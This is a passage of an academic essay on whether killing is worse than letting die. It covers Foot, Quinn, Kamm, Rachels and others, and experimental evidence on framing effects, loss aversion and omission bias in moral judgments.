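The original disease problem is still a clear case of allowing deaths. By Foot's test, the officials have started no fatal sequence, because the epidemic began without them. By Quinn's, their most direct contribution to the 400 deaths is a failure to protect those people. By Woollard's, the missing protection is a background condition, since the 400 are not described as already having protection. These answers are the same for A and C, and they also hold for the gamble, because if it fails, all 600 people die of the disease.

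Kamm's verdict that both programmes merely allow deaths has a similar basis. As Colombo's 2018 paper explains it, no programme intrudes on anyone's body or possessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Kamm, the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where there is more than one sufficient cause. Here that means 600 deaths, whether the description says "saved" or "die". (She has a finer distinction between imposed losses, unprevented losses and denied gains, but it doesn't change this label.)

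In the bodyguard model, the death of each of the 400 requires both the disease and a lack of protection. This is the same equation as before, with the disease in Alice's place and the officials in the bodyguard's. If protection is not the norm, the officials allow the death. If a reader considers it normal for everyone to be protected, the officials do harm. "400 people will die" might well encourage that thought, which makes Colombo's hypothesis about the wording more precise. But either default applies to A and C alike. The two can get different labels only if the default changes with the verb, and both groups read the same story about the same unusual disease.

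Colombo's objection that Kamm starts from a definition rather than from intuitions about cases doesn't save the defence. Foot, Quinn and Woollard arrived at their tests through cases about jeeps, trains and boulders, and such rules are meant to be extended from clear cases to unclear ones. It also matters that tests that give different results for respirators give the same result here. Colombo's better point is that a good theory should explain why some people still see C as doing harm. The bodyguard model might explain this without showing that they are right.

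Changing the facts can turn an allowed death into a caused one. By Foot's test, curing all 600 people with a drug whose side effects kill 400 of them is killing. Kamm thinks a killing can be morally equivalent to letting die if it shares the essential features of letting die. That may apply here, because the 400 would have died without the drug and so lose only life that the drug gave them. An experimenter could get a clearer contrast by adding 400 healthy people to the story. One programme would save 200 of the 600 patients and not affect the healthy people. The other would save all 600 patients but release fumes that kill the 400 healthy people. Either way 400 of the 1,000 people die, but only the second programme kills people who were not otherwise in danger.

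### Why killing might be harder to justify

So far this only sorts cases. Somebody could accept all the labels and deny that they matter.

Foot thinks the distinction between causing and allowing a death matters because people have two kinds of rights. A right to non-interference forbids others to do certain things to you, while a right to goods or services requires them to help. Interfering with someone typically needs more justification than withholding help. The five people's need excuses the rescuers from helping the man in Rescue I, but it does not entitle them to run over the man in Rescue II.

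Quinn argues, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the first kind of right is stronger because a person's body is his own. Suppose we may kill the man on the road whenever others gain more than he loses. Then whether we may kill him depends only on that comparison, and his refusal makes no difference. He has no real say over his body, which in effect belongs to the community.

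Frances Howard-Snyder, a co-author of the encyclopedia's entry, objects that this doesn't favour any particular set of rights. A morality that gave special protection to the upper half of the body would also give people some say over that half. Woollard tries to fill the gap by arguing that for a body to be mine, others must not damage it without my permission, and I must not have to lend it out whenever that would do more good. If the protection also covered harms that other people merely allow, they would have to use their bodies to protect mine, and I would have to do the same for them, so we would each have authority over the other's body. Only a rule that is stricter about doing harm than about allowing it gives each person both protection and freedom.

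I think this is the best argument for the doctrine, but it depends on bodies belonging to people in this strong sense, which someone could deny. It also doesn't determine how strict the rule should be. Woollard accepts that the protection isn't absolute, but thinks our authority over our bodies would mean little if it disappeared whenever something important was at stake. That leaves a very wide range of cases unsettled between killing one person to save five and killing one to save a million.

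Another argument for the doctrine is based on what we would have to accept without it. Colombo quotes Woollard's claim that morality would then either permit us to kill to protect our personal projects or require constant sacrifice to save others. In Foot's version, keeping money for a winter coat instead of giving it to charity would be no better than murdering someone to pay for the coat. Few people can believe that, but the philosopher James Rachels maintains in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, though he admits that this may at first seem "wildly implausible". The argument shows what rejecting the doctrine would imply, but it doesn't refute that position for someone prepared to live with a very demanding morality.

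### Rachels's bathtub

Rachels also argues directly that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. The cases are meant to differ only in that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die, and Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concludes that when ordinary killings are worse, something else must explain it, such as the motive.

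The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. Scott Hill argues that the cases aren't alike, because Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, while Smith couldn't merely let him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a cousin finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and thinks this is worse than what Smith or Jones did. Kamm thinks that if it would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Both replies depend on people sharing these intuitions, and I'm not sure how many do.

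Quinn's reply is stronger because it is consistent with Rachels's verdict. The doctrine is about how hard an act is to justify, not how bad the act is when it is unjustified. It is easier to justify the police entering your home without permission than an ordinary citizen doing so, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing can be harder to justify than letting die even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked.

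Foot similarly argues that charity and the special care we owe to children both required Jones to save the boy, so he broke a duty as serious as the one Smith broke. In Rescue I, the need to save five people overrides the duty to help, and the distinction between causing and allowing death then determines whether the act is right or wrong. On this view, a factor can matter in one pair of cases and not in another.

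Shelly Kagan has given the general form of this reply, although he is a critic of the doctrine. Rachels's inference works only if moral factors add up, so that killing contributes the same amount in every case. Kagan sees no reason why they should add rather than, say, multiply. If one well-matched pair of cases could settle the question for every other pair, the bathtub pair would prove that killing is never worse in itself than letting die, and a pair like the Rescue cases would prove that it is. These conclusions contradict each other, so the inference must be bad.

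This defeats the argument from the bathtub to the Rescue cases, but it also weakens the defender's position, because by the same reasoning the Rescue cases alone prove nothing about vaccination programmes.

### Kagan and Bennett

Kagan and Jonathan Bennett argue instead that no account of the distinction both fits our intuitions and picks out something that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kagan's example of a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If we test for killing by imagining that the agent never existed, the king killed his brother, who would otherwise have inherited the throne and lived. If we ask instead whether the brother would have lived had the king behaved differently, every failure to save someone counts as killing.

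On Bennett's account, an agent's relevance to a death is positive if most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it, and negative if most would have. Putting salt on a slug is positive, because nearly anything else you might have done would have left it alive. Failing to move a slug out of the path of a car is negative. Bennett argues that the number of alternatives obviously has no moral importance. He thinks killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone.

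Quinn's counterexamples suggest that Bennett is describing the wrong distinction. If Henry stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this, so by Bennett's count Henry kills Bill by staying still. If the bomb is instead wired to a motion detector that almost any movement sets off, then by the same count Henry merely allows Bill's death by waving an arm. Both labels seem backwards. Bennett replies that people too readily assume you can't do harm by keeping still. Someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates has done her harm. Bennett's point about stillness is fair, but it doesn't make the arm-waving look like allowing harm.

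Bennett's explanation in terms of effort also has a problem. In Woollard's first two boulder cases, Bob can avoid Victor's death only by giving up his own life, in one case by not pushing the boulder and in the other by using his car to stop it. Yet most people think Bob is allowed to let the boulder roll but not to push it. Bennett would have to say that a habit formed in easier cases is misleading them. Woollard also holds that the number of alternatives matters morally. Requiring Bob to put his car in one particular place takes over his use of it, while forbidding him to put it in one place leaves him nearly all his freedom.

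Critics can also point to the trolley problem, where many people think the bystander may divert the trolley away from five people and towards one. Foot answers that diverting a threat is a special case, different from starting a new one. Kamm replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by imagining five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it shouldn't matter whether the bystander turns the trolley. But turning it seems clearly wrong, so the distinction apparently still matters, even though saving more lives can outweigh it.

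### What a defender must show

The doctrine can support a choice about deaths only if one option starts whatever kills people, or takes from them something that was theirs, and the other option doesn't. The options in the disease problem don't differ in this way. A person may have other reasons to choose A or D, but the doctrine gives no reason to choose A in one version and D in the other.

Even when there is a fact about whether a death is caused or allowed, the defender still has to explain why it matters in that case, since defenders answer Rachels by giving up the idea that it matters equally in every case. On the rights view, the defender must show that the victims have a claim they haven't waived and nothing overrides. People who knowingly volunteered for a risky vaccine don't have the same complaint as people poisoned by the factory that makes it. The defender must also say roughly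 how many extra deaths are worth accepting to avoid killing someone, because a rule that is merely "stricter" about killing than about letting die doesn't settle whether to kill ten people or let a thousand die.

Whether the distinction between causing and allowing a death matters depends on how it is justified. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* separates pragmatic justifications, which appeal to the benefits of a practice among fallible people, from intrinsic ones, which say that the distinction matters in itself. Colombo defends something close to the first. On this view, "doing" and "allowing" are quick labels that usually reflect things like intention, the likelihood of harm and the breaking of social norms, and they become less reliable in unfamiliar or poorly described cases. Anyone who defends a framing effect this way has to show that the labels reflect a difference in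 one of those things, but in the disease problem they are all the same under both wordings.

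## Testing whether loss aversion explains the moral intuition

Philosophers who defend the doctrine of doing and allowing start from intuitions about pairs of cases. In the Rescue cases, people hurrying to save five others may leave one man to die elsewhere, but they may not drive over a man stuck on the road. If these intuitions come from the same habits that make people switch programmes in the disease problem, the moral defence of the switch is circular, because it uses one framing effect to excuse another.

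### Horowitz's argument

Tamara Horowitz made this objection in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998). As Dreisbach reconstructs it, the argument has five steps:

1. In Rescue I, the rescuers either save the one man or fail to save him. People take his death as the reference point, so leaving him is only a missed gain.
2. In Rescue II, the rescuers either kill the man or spare him. People take his survival as the reference point, so his death is a loss.
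3. People give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.
4. The man's death therefore counts for more in Rescue II, and killing him seems worse than letting him die.
5. This explanation needs no moral principle, and psychologists can test it. The intuitions therefore don't show that people accept the doctrine, and they don't support it.

Quinn had treated these intuitions as evidence that people implicitly accept the doctrine. Horowitz replied that those who share them are "mistaken in thinking that they are making a moral judgment at all". The argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because learning where a judgment came from can give someone a reason to distrust it without changing what the judgment is about. Parents probably care about their children because evolution made them care, but their belief that neglecting a child is wrong is still a moral belief.

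### Whether loss aversion is strong enough

Horowitz assumes that people value each part of an option separately and then add up the results. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted formula assigns a value of about 4.1 to saving five people, 1 to saving one, and −2.25 to killing one.

| | Save the five | Don't save the five |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue I | 4.1 (the one man is a missed gain) | 1 (the one man is saved) |
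| Rescue II | 4.1 − 2.25, or about 1.9 | 0 (the man on the road is spared) |

The preference for saving the five is weaker in Rescue II, but someone who followed this formula would still drive over the man. They would refuse to kill one person to save two, but not to save three. The loss factor would have to be above 4.1 for them to refuse when five lives are at stake, and above 31 when fifty are. Counting the five as losses if they drown weakens Horowitz's explanation further, because leaving them then counts as even worse.

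Dreisbach's version of the calculation, which counts lives from a single starting point for everyone, has the same problem. Saving the five scores 5 against −3 in Rescue I, and 3 against −4 in Rescue II. Horowitz can therefore explain why the reasons for saving the five seem less compelling in Rescue II. But Quinn's intuition is that the rescuers are not permitted to save the five that way, and the calculation recommends it.

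The factor of 2.25 comes from gambles with money, and people may be much more averse to losing lives. Horowitz relies on the disease problem to connect prospect theory with moral cases, but that problem can't show that people are more averse to losing lives, because the switch in their choices doesn't depend on loss aversion.

The two sets of cases also differ in what moves the reference point. In the disease problem, the wording moves it while the programmes stay the same. In the Rescue cases the facts change too, since if the jeep never comes, the man on the road will live and the other man will die. Responding to that difference isn't a framing effect, even if loss aversion produces the response.

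### Kamm's three kinds of loss and gain

Frances Kamm replied in the next issue of the same journal, in *Moral intuitions, cognitive psychology, and the harming-versus-not-aiding distinction* (1998), and returned to the subject in a later book. According to Colombo, Kamm's position is that losing and not gaining describe where a person ends up compared with a baseline, while doing and allowing describe how the person got there. The two distinctions often coincide, because people who do harm usually impose a loss. But people can also allow a loss, and Kamm distinguishes imposed losses, unprevented losses and denied gains.

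Injuries illustrate this better than deaths, since nobody can restore a lost life. Suppose a paramedic is driving to save five people, and in each of three cases a man ends the day with one leg:

- Imposed loss: the man is stuck on the road, and the paramedic drives over his leg.
- Unprevented loss: a falling beam is about to crush his leg, and the paramedic doesn't stop to pull him clear.
- Denied gain: he lost the leg years ago. Surgeons could give him a new one today if the paramedic stopped to deliver their equipment, but the paramedic drives on.

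| Case | Change for the man | If only loss aversion matters | If only the doctrine matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed loss | Two legs to one | Equally bad as the unprevented loss | Hardest to justify |
| Unprevented loss | Two legs to one | Equally bad as the imposed loss | Easier to justify |
| Denied gain | One leg to one | Least bad | Easier to justify |

Kamm would rank the imposed loss as the most objectionable of the three and the denied gain as the least. The comparison between the first two cases matters most, because the man loses the same thing in both. If people think the paramedic may leave him under the beam but may not drive over him, loss aversion can't fully explain their intuition.

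Horowitz could answer that once the beam is falling, people think of the leg as already lost, so failing to save it is only a missed gain. That would preserve the prediction, but it makes the reference point whatever would happen to the man without the paramedic. Horowitz would then be explaining the intuition by people's sensitivity to a fact that Kamm and Foot, who defend the intuition, think is morally important. To avoid this, someone testing the loss-aversion account should say in advance how to find the reference point, for example by asking a separate group what they think the man has at the start.

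A fourth case would test the accounts in the opposite direction. Suppose somebody destroys the new leg on its way to the hospital, after the man has paid for it. He still has one leg, as he did that morning. If that is the reference point, loss aversion implies that this case is like the denied gain, but under Woollard's version of the doctrine it counts as doing harm because the leg belonged to him.

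Colombo points out that to show the moral distinction is nothing but loss aversion, critics would need a pair of cases that differ only in doing versus allowing, with gains and losses held equal. If people judged both cases alike, Horowitz would have strong support. According to Colombo, the examples critics actually use resemble the disease problem, which mixes the distinction between doing and allowing with the distinction between gains and losses.

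Kamm applies the same terms to the disease problem. The 400 deaths look like denied gains in the "saved" version and unprevented losses in the "die" version. This might explain why people mind the deaths more in the "die" version even though they don't think anybody has been killed. But it doesn't justify the switch, because the 400 people are in the same position in both versions.

Kamm also argues that once people think carefully about who causes what, wording no longer affects their judgments about doing and allowing. Colombo accepts that the moral distinction is separate from loss aversion but rejects this further claim, because people can be misled about which side of a real distinction a case falls on. This objection seems right.

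### What reflection can add

Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, argues that even if Horowitz is right about where the Rescue intuitions come from, this doesn't undermine Quinn's argument, because Horowitz misunderstands how people use reflection to assess their first reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method named in van Roojen's title. People adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree, and they may give up any judgment along the way. They should consider findings from psychology, among other things.

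Someone who learns about loss aversion can therefore ask whether anything else supports treating the Rescue cases differently. They might decide that the man on the road has a claim against the rescuers, because he would live without their help and they would be taking his life to save others. If that reason seems good after reflection, they can keep the judgment, whatever first produced it. They won't find a similar reason to treat programmes A and C differently.

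People may use reflection to make excuses for what they already feel. The encyclopedia discusses a safeguard called the independence constraint, under which a background theory supports a principle only if the theory doesn't rest on the same judgments as the principle. The argument that people's bodies belong to them partly meets this condition because it draws on judgments about consent and control as well as rescue cases.

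The argument about bodies concerns who gets to decide what happens to them. A man who would sell his knee cheaply can still object if someone takes it without asking. A critic might say that the feeling of ownership is itself a bias, pointing to the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they have it. Colombo describes a survey in which people demanded more money to give up a knee than to forgo getting a lost one back. But this effect concerns how much people value what they have, which is a separate question from who gets to decide.

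### Sinnott-Armstrong's general argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has a broader argument that doesn't depend on loss aversion. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives its premises, which amount to this:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions aren't justified unless other beliefs support them.
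2. Where intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions aren't justified unless other beliefs support them.

Sinnott-Armstrong is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any supporting argument. His conclusion doesn't imply that killing is no worse than letting die. The argument about bodies is already the kind of support he asks for, but merely reporting that driving over the man seems wrong is not.

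Demaree-Cotton objects to the second premise. If a change of wording would alter only one judgment in a hundred, those judgments are subject to framing but still fairly reliable. The argument needs the stronger claim that wording is likely enough to determine the answer to make the judgments unreliable. Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit on the chance of error but suggests that 45% is clearly too much.

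### How much the wording matters

The trolley experiment with "kill" and "save" wordings comes from Petrinovich and O'Neill's *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996). Demaree-Cotton reports that people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the text described this as saving the five than as killing the one.

This result is a problem for anyone who trusts a single reaction to a trolley case. It gives less support to Horowitz's explanation, because the two wordings also draw attention to different people, and readers may care more about whoever the sentence mentions. It also doesn't show that people respond only to the words. A better test would describe both Rescue cases in terms of saving, and also describe both in terms of killing or dying. If the difference between the cases disappeared when the wording matched, Horowitz's explanation would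 look much stronger.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) is the largest meta-analysis of the evidence, covering 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The wording in these experiments stressed either good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50, or about 22 percentage points where choices split roughly evenly. When the same people read both, it was d = 0.67, but this figure uses a different kind of standard deviation, so the two can't be compared directly.

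Small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and many results were suspiciously close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. After a correction that added 93 estimated missing results, the effect fell to d = 0.22, or about 10 points. That is probably too low for the disease problem itself, because Klein and colleagues found d = 0.60 when they gave it to 36 samples and reported all of them.

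The meta-analysis is also less general than its title suggests. Of its 243 effect sizes, 207 (85%) came from the disease problem, 116 from the original and 91 from modified versions. It therefore mostly measures how people choose between rescue programmes, rather than whether they think killing is worse than letting die. The effect was about as large in scenarios without risk to human lives (0.43) as in those with it (0.51). A special reluctance to cause deaths can't explain the effect where no lives are at risk, although only 25 effect sizes came from such scenarios.

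### Professional philosophers

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether philosophers are less susceptible to framing effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read a disease scenario and a nuclear meltdown scenario, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying.

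In the first scenario they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among other participants, 83% chose it under "die" and 43% under "saved". The gap was 47 percentage points for philosophers and 40 for the others, and chance could easily explain that 7-point difference.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and encouraged them to use the time to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". These participants took almost twice as long to answer, but the effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who already knew about framing effects, or the 13% who considered themselves experts on them.

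Some participants may have noticed the connection between the two scenarios. In the second scenario, choices moved towards those other people made when they saw the opposite wording first, as if people were trying to stick to their earlier answers. This also counts against the idea that participants read "200" as "at least 200". The second scenario used the same phrasing, so that reading should have produced the same pattern in both.

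These results suggest that neither training nor a short pause will remove the problem from human preference data. They are weaker evidence against van Roojen, because nobody showed the participants both versions of the same problem and asked whether any difference between them could justify different answers, and reflective equilibrium takes much longer than 15 seconds. The experiment also tested only two scenarios of one type, and there are some signs that philosophers resist certain other framings better than most people do.

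### Weaker judgments and reversed judgments

A frame can make someone less sure that an act is wrong, or it can reverse their judgment so that they think the act is right. Average ratings can suggest which change occurred, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley questions. Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, and the order of the cases affected the ratings. Pushing a man in front of the trolley averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, so the average stayed on the bad side of neutral. Diverting the trolley with a switch averaged 3.2 when it came first but 4.2 when it came after a more troubling case, so the average moved from mildly good to slightly bad.

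Even the second result doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds, since an average can cross the neutral point through small shifts by many people or large shifts by a few. Changes in the strength of an intuition matter too. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that intuitions with fairly stable content may still be problematic if framing changes their strength. This is especially relevant to the doctrine, because someone who always thinks killing is worse than letting die may still change how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid killing.

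Demaree-Cotton tries to estimate how many people would change their answer under a different frame from the gap between two groups. If 90% of one group call an act right and only 20% of the other do, about 70% of people would have answered differently. Across 30 significant effects from earlier experiments, this method gave an average of 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Most of these experiments changed the order of cases rather than the wording. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas because they asked people what to choose or do, without separating moral judgments from other preferences.

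McDonald and colleagues reject this method, and it does have a serious flaw. The gap gives only the smallest possible share of people who reverse, because some may switch in the unusual direction and cancel out others. The largest possible share is much higher:

| Groups compared | Choosing the first option under each frame | Share who could be reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 72% and 22% | 50% to 94% |
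| Philosophers' first scenario | 68% and 21% | 47% to 89% |
| An imaginary 20-point gap | 60% and 40% | 20% to 100% |

The upper limits are unlikely, since there is no obvious reason why so many people would respond to the wording in the opposite direction to the one expected. But comparing separate groups cannot rule them out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people under different frames for four kinds of moral framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such experiments also need a control group that answers the same version twice, because some people change their answers even when the frame stays the same.

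At least half the people in the original disease problem, then, would probably have switched programmes under the other wording, while typical effects on moral judgments imply a minimum nearer one in five. Neither number is an error rate, because a judgment that reverses is wrong under only one of the two frames, and judgments that never change can be wrong too. A 20% reversal rate therefore guarantees errors in only 10% of cases on average. Choosing a different programme also isn't necessarily a change of moral judgment, since someone might think both programmes are permissible and choose between them based on the wording.

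Whether people judge acts separately or together can matter as much as how the acts are worded. *Moral preference reversals*, by Rebekah Sager and colleagues, reports three reversals of moral judgment across six studies with 719 participants. In one, people who judged the acts separately rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When people judged the two acts together, the ranking reversed. A value model trained on separate ratings could therefore rank the acts in the opposite order from one trained on side-by-side comparisons.

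People's general moral principles may be more stable than their verdicts on cases. Demaree-Cotton reports an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman that compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. When the snatching came first, 38% of philosophers rated the two as equally bad or good, compared with 25% when it came second. But the order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers agreed that actively killing one person to save others is worse than allowing one to die: 54% agreed in one order and 58% in the other. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* offers some further evidence that people's views about which features matter are not easily changed by framing.

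A developer could ask people directly, under both wordings of the problem, whether it matters that a programme causes the deaths. If people said yes under both, that would be better evidence of a moral conviction than their choice between programmes. It wouldn't show that they can recognise which programmes cause deaths, so the developer would have to check separately how they apply the principle.

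## Separating moral judgment from a preference for not acting

Someone can believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one and still refuse to act for unrelated reasons. They might dread being blamed, expect to regret a decision that goes badly, or just find it easier to leave things alone. Their choices would look the same whether the moral belief or one of these other motives led them to refuse. Psychologists who study omission bias have tried to tell these motives apart, mostly by writing pairs of cases in which an act and an omission lead to the same harm.

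### Matching the act and the omission

Everyday omissions differ from acts in ways that matter on any moral view. People who fail to help often didn't know help was needed, and people who go out of their way to hurt someone usually want the harm more than people who let it happen. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tried to remove these differences in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, a club tennis player called John is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. In a second story, Ellen witnesses a car accident and protects the guilty driver by lying to the police or keeping quiet.

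The 57 students read the endings side by side, so they could see that John wanted the same thing in each. They rated immorality on a scale from 0 to −100 and explained their ratings in writing. 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and 68% rated Ellen's silence as less immoral than her lie. Almost nobody rated silence as more immoral. Among those who saw a difference, the gap averaged 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

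In a follow-up, Spranca and colleagues made it more obvious that John's intentions were the same in both endings. John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it, so John says nothing. Of 36 students, 33 agreed that John was trying to bring about the same thing in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still thought the recommendation was more immoral. In Ellen's case, 5 of 33 did. Both shares are less than half of those in the first experiment. Some of the drop may come from other changes, because the students were no longer told how the story ended and the question was worded differently. Even so, a minority clearly distinguished between acts and omissions that they considered equally ill-intentioned.

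A third story also tested the role of intention. Sam, a mechanic, can switch a runaway train between a track where three men are working and a track where two are. Of 32 students, 21 thought it was worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it heading for them. If this were only because acts seem more deliberate, they should also have given Sam extra credit for switching the train towards the two men. Only 10 students did, while 9 thought it was better to leave the train heading for the two men than to switch it towards them.

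The students' written reasons suggest that similar ratings can reflect quite different views. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow", which is close to Foot's account of allowing a death. Another wrote, "Choosing to do nothing isn't really immoral." That view would excuse almost any omission, including the bodyguard's failure to give the antidote.

### When each reader sees only one version

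People who compare an act and an omission side by side may guess what the experiment is about. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore gave each of 313 American adults only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the acts as more immoral, with d = 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the accident. With effects of this size, a randomly chosen person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the omission about 63% of the time.

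In this design, however, readers can no longer see that the intentions match. Jamison and colleagues found that people thought John and Ellen intended the harm more when they acted (d = 0.28 and 0.58), so some of the difference in immorality ratings may come from this belief. People also rated acts higher on what Jamison and colleagues call causality (d = 0.27 and 0.21), but the question was about foresight, namely whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan". Someone could agree completely and still think that Ivan Lendl's own order caused the stomach ache.

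*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combines 49 effects from 21 samples. The overall effect is g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is a measure almost identical to d. The meta-analysis found some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. This wide interval includes both a small effect and one larger than Klein and colleagues found for the disease problem.

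Yeung, Yay and Feldman also found stronger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This matters for anyone who learns values from choices, because a person can think John's silence less immoral than his recommendation without being any more willing to let someone come to harm. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The omission strategy* that psychologists should separate people's own choices from their judgments of others, because the explanations may differ. Parents deciding about a vaccine may be trying to avoid regret, but the students judging John had no decision of their own to regret.

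### Perceived causation and intention

In the tennis experiment, 26 of the students who judged the act more harshly also gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this was a good reason for their ratings. But their moral judgments might have led them to see a greater causal role, rather than the reverse, because moral judgments influence causal ones. People consider a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present.

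Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, got around this problem with cases in which nothing important was at stake. In one moral case, Ed is driving five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. Jack is on the same errand and could let a falling climber grab the cord, but only by slowing down. In the trivial versions, the driver is on his way to the theatre and the climber is a rock. Twenty people judged the moral cases and another twenty the trivial ones. The table shows, in points on a seven-point scale, how much more they attributed to the act than to the omission, or how much less permissible they thought the act was.

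| Gap between act and omission | Lives at stake | Trivial stakes |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person caused the outcome | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| How much the person intended the outcome | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| How impermissible the behaviour was | 0.84 | None |

People saw knocking a rock off a cliff as more of a cause of its fall than failing to catch it, and the difference was just as large when a climber fell. Moral disapproval can't explain the difference for the rock, because nobody disapproved of knocking it off. People also saw knocking something off as more intentional than failing to catch it. That difference was twice as large when lives were at stake, so disapproval may have contributed to it.

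Cushman and Young then looked at cases in which someone either caused harm by accident or tried to cause harm and failed. For example, a burglar running from a policeman might knock over a barrel or fail to stop it from falling. Five hundred people rated wrongness from 1 to 7. They rated acts as worse than omissions when the harm was accidental (2.73 against 2.41), but as slightly less bad when someone intended harm and nobody got hurt (4.86 against 5.15). The usual pattern therefore seems to depend on someone having caused harm.

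The gap between acts and omissions was only 0.17 points when the burglar and others like him deliberately caused harm for selfish reasons. It was 0.97 in another experiment, where people rated the wrongness of sacrificing one person to save five. This difference fits Quinn's reply to the bathtub example, because the burglar has no justification to begin with, while Ed has five passengers to save. Cushman and Young suggest, less philosophically, that people may be uniformly harsh about selfish harm. The two sets of stories differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

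People also distinguished more between acts and omissions when asked how much punishment someone deserved (3.5 against 2.15) than when asked how wrong the behaviour was. Cushman and Young expected this, since punishment depends heavily on who caused the harm. But American law also punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions, and people's answers may have reflected the law.

Cushman and Young suggest that people may take a distinction from ordinary causal thinking and restate it as a moral principle. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can accept most of this and still defend the moral intuition. Foot's distinction is itself about causes, so on this view people are right to judge John by what he caused. Spranca and colleagues disagree, because they think the only relevant question is whether another option would have changed the outcome. No rating experiment can settle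 this disagreement, since both sides can agree about how people think.

One of Spranca and colleagues' later experiments suggests that people care about more than whether someone moved. A soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. Either he leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way, or he happens to be blocking it and doesn't step aside. The message would have arrived without him only in the second case. Both are omissions, so a mere preference for doing nothing wouldn't explain why 14 of 27 people thought that blocking the antenna was worse and none thought the opposite.

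### How much risk people accept from a vaccine

The vaccination experiments are about decisions rather than blame. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), people imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Participants gave the highest rate of vaccine deaths at which they would still vaccinate their own child or support a law requiring vaccination. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept any rate below 10 per 10,000 and be indifferent at 10.

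| What kills the vaccinated children | Highest rate accepted for own child | Highest rate accepted for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the vaccine | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Side effects, but only in a susceptible group that no test can identify | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The flu, because the vaccine sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |

These are averages from 20 people, in deaths per 10,000. People accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed to prevent them than when it caused them. A defender of the doctrine would want this comparison, since the total number of deaths is the same.

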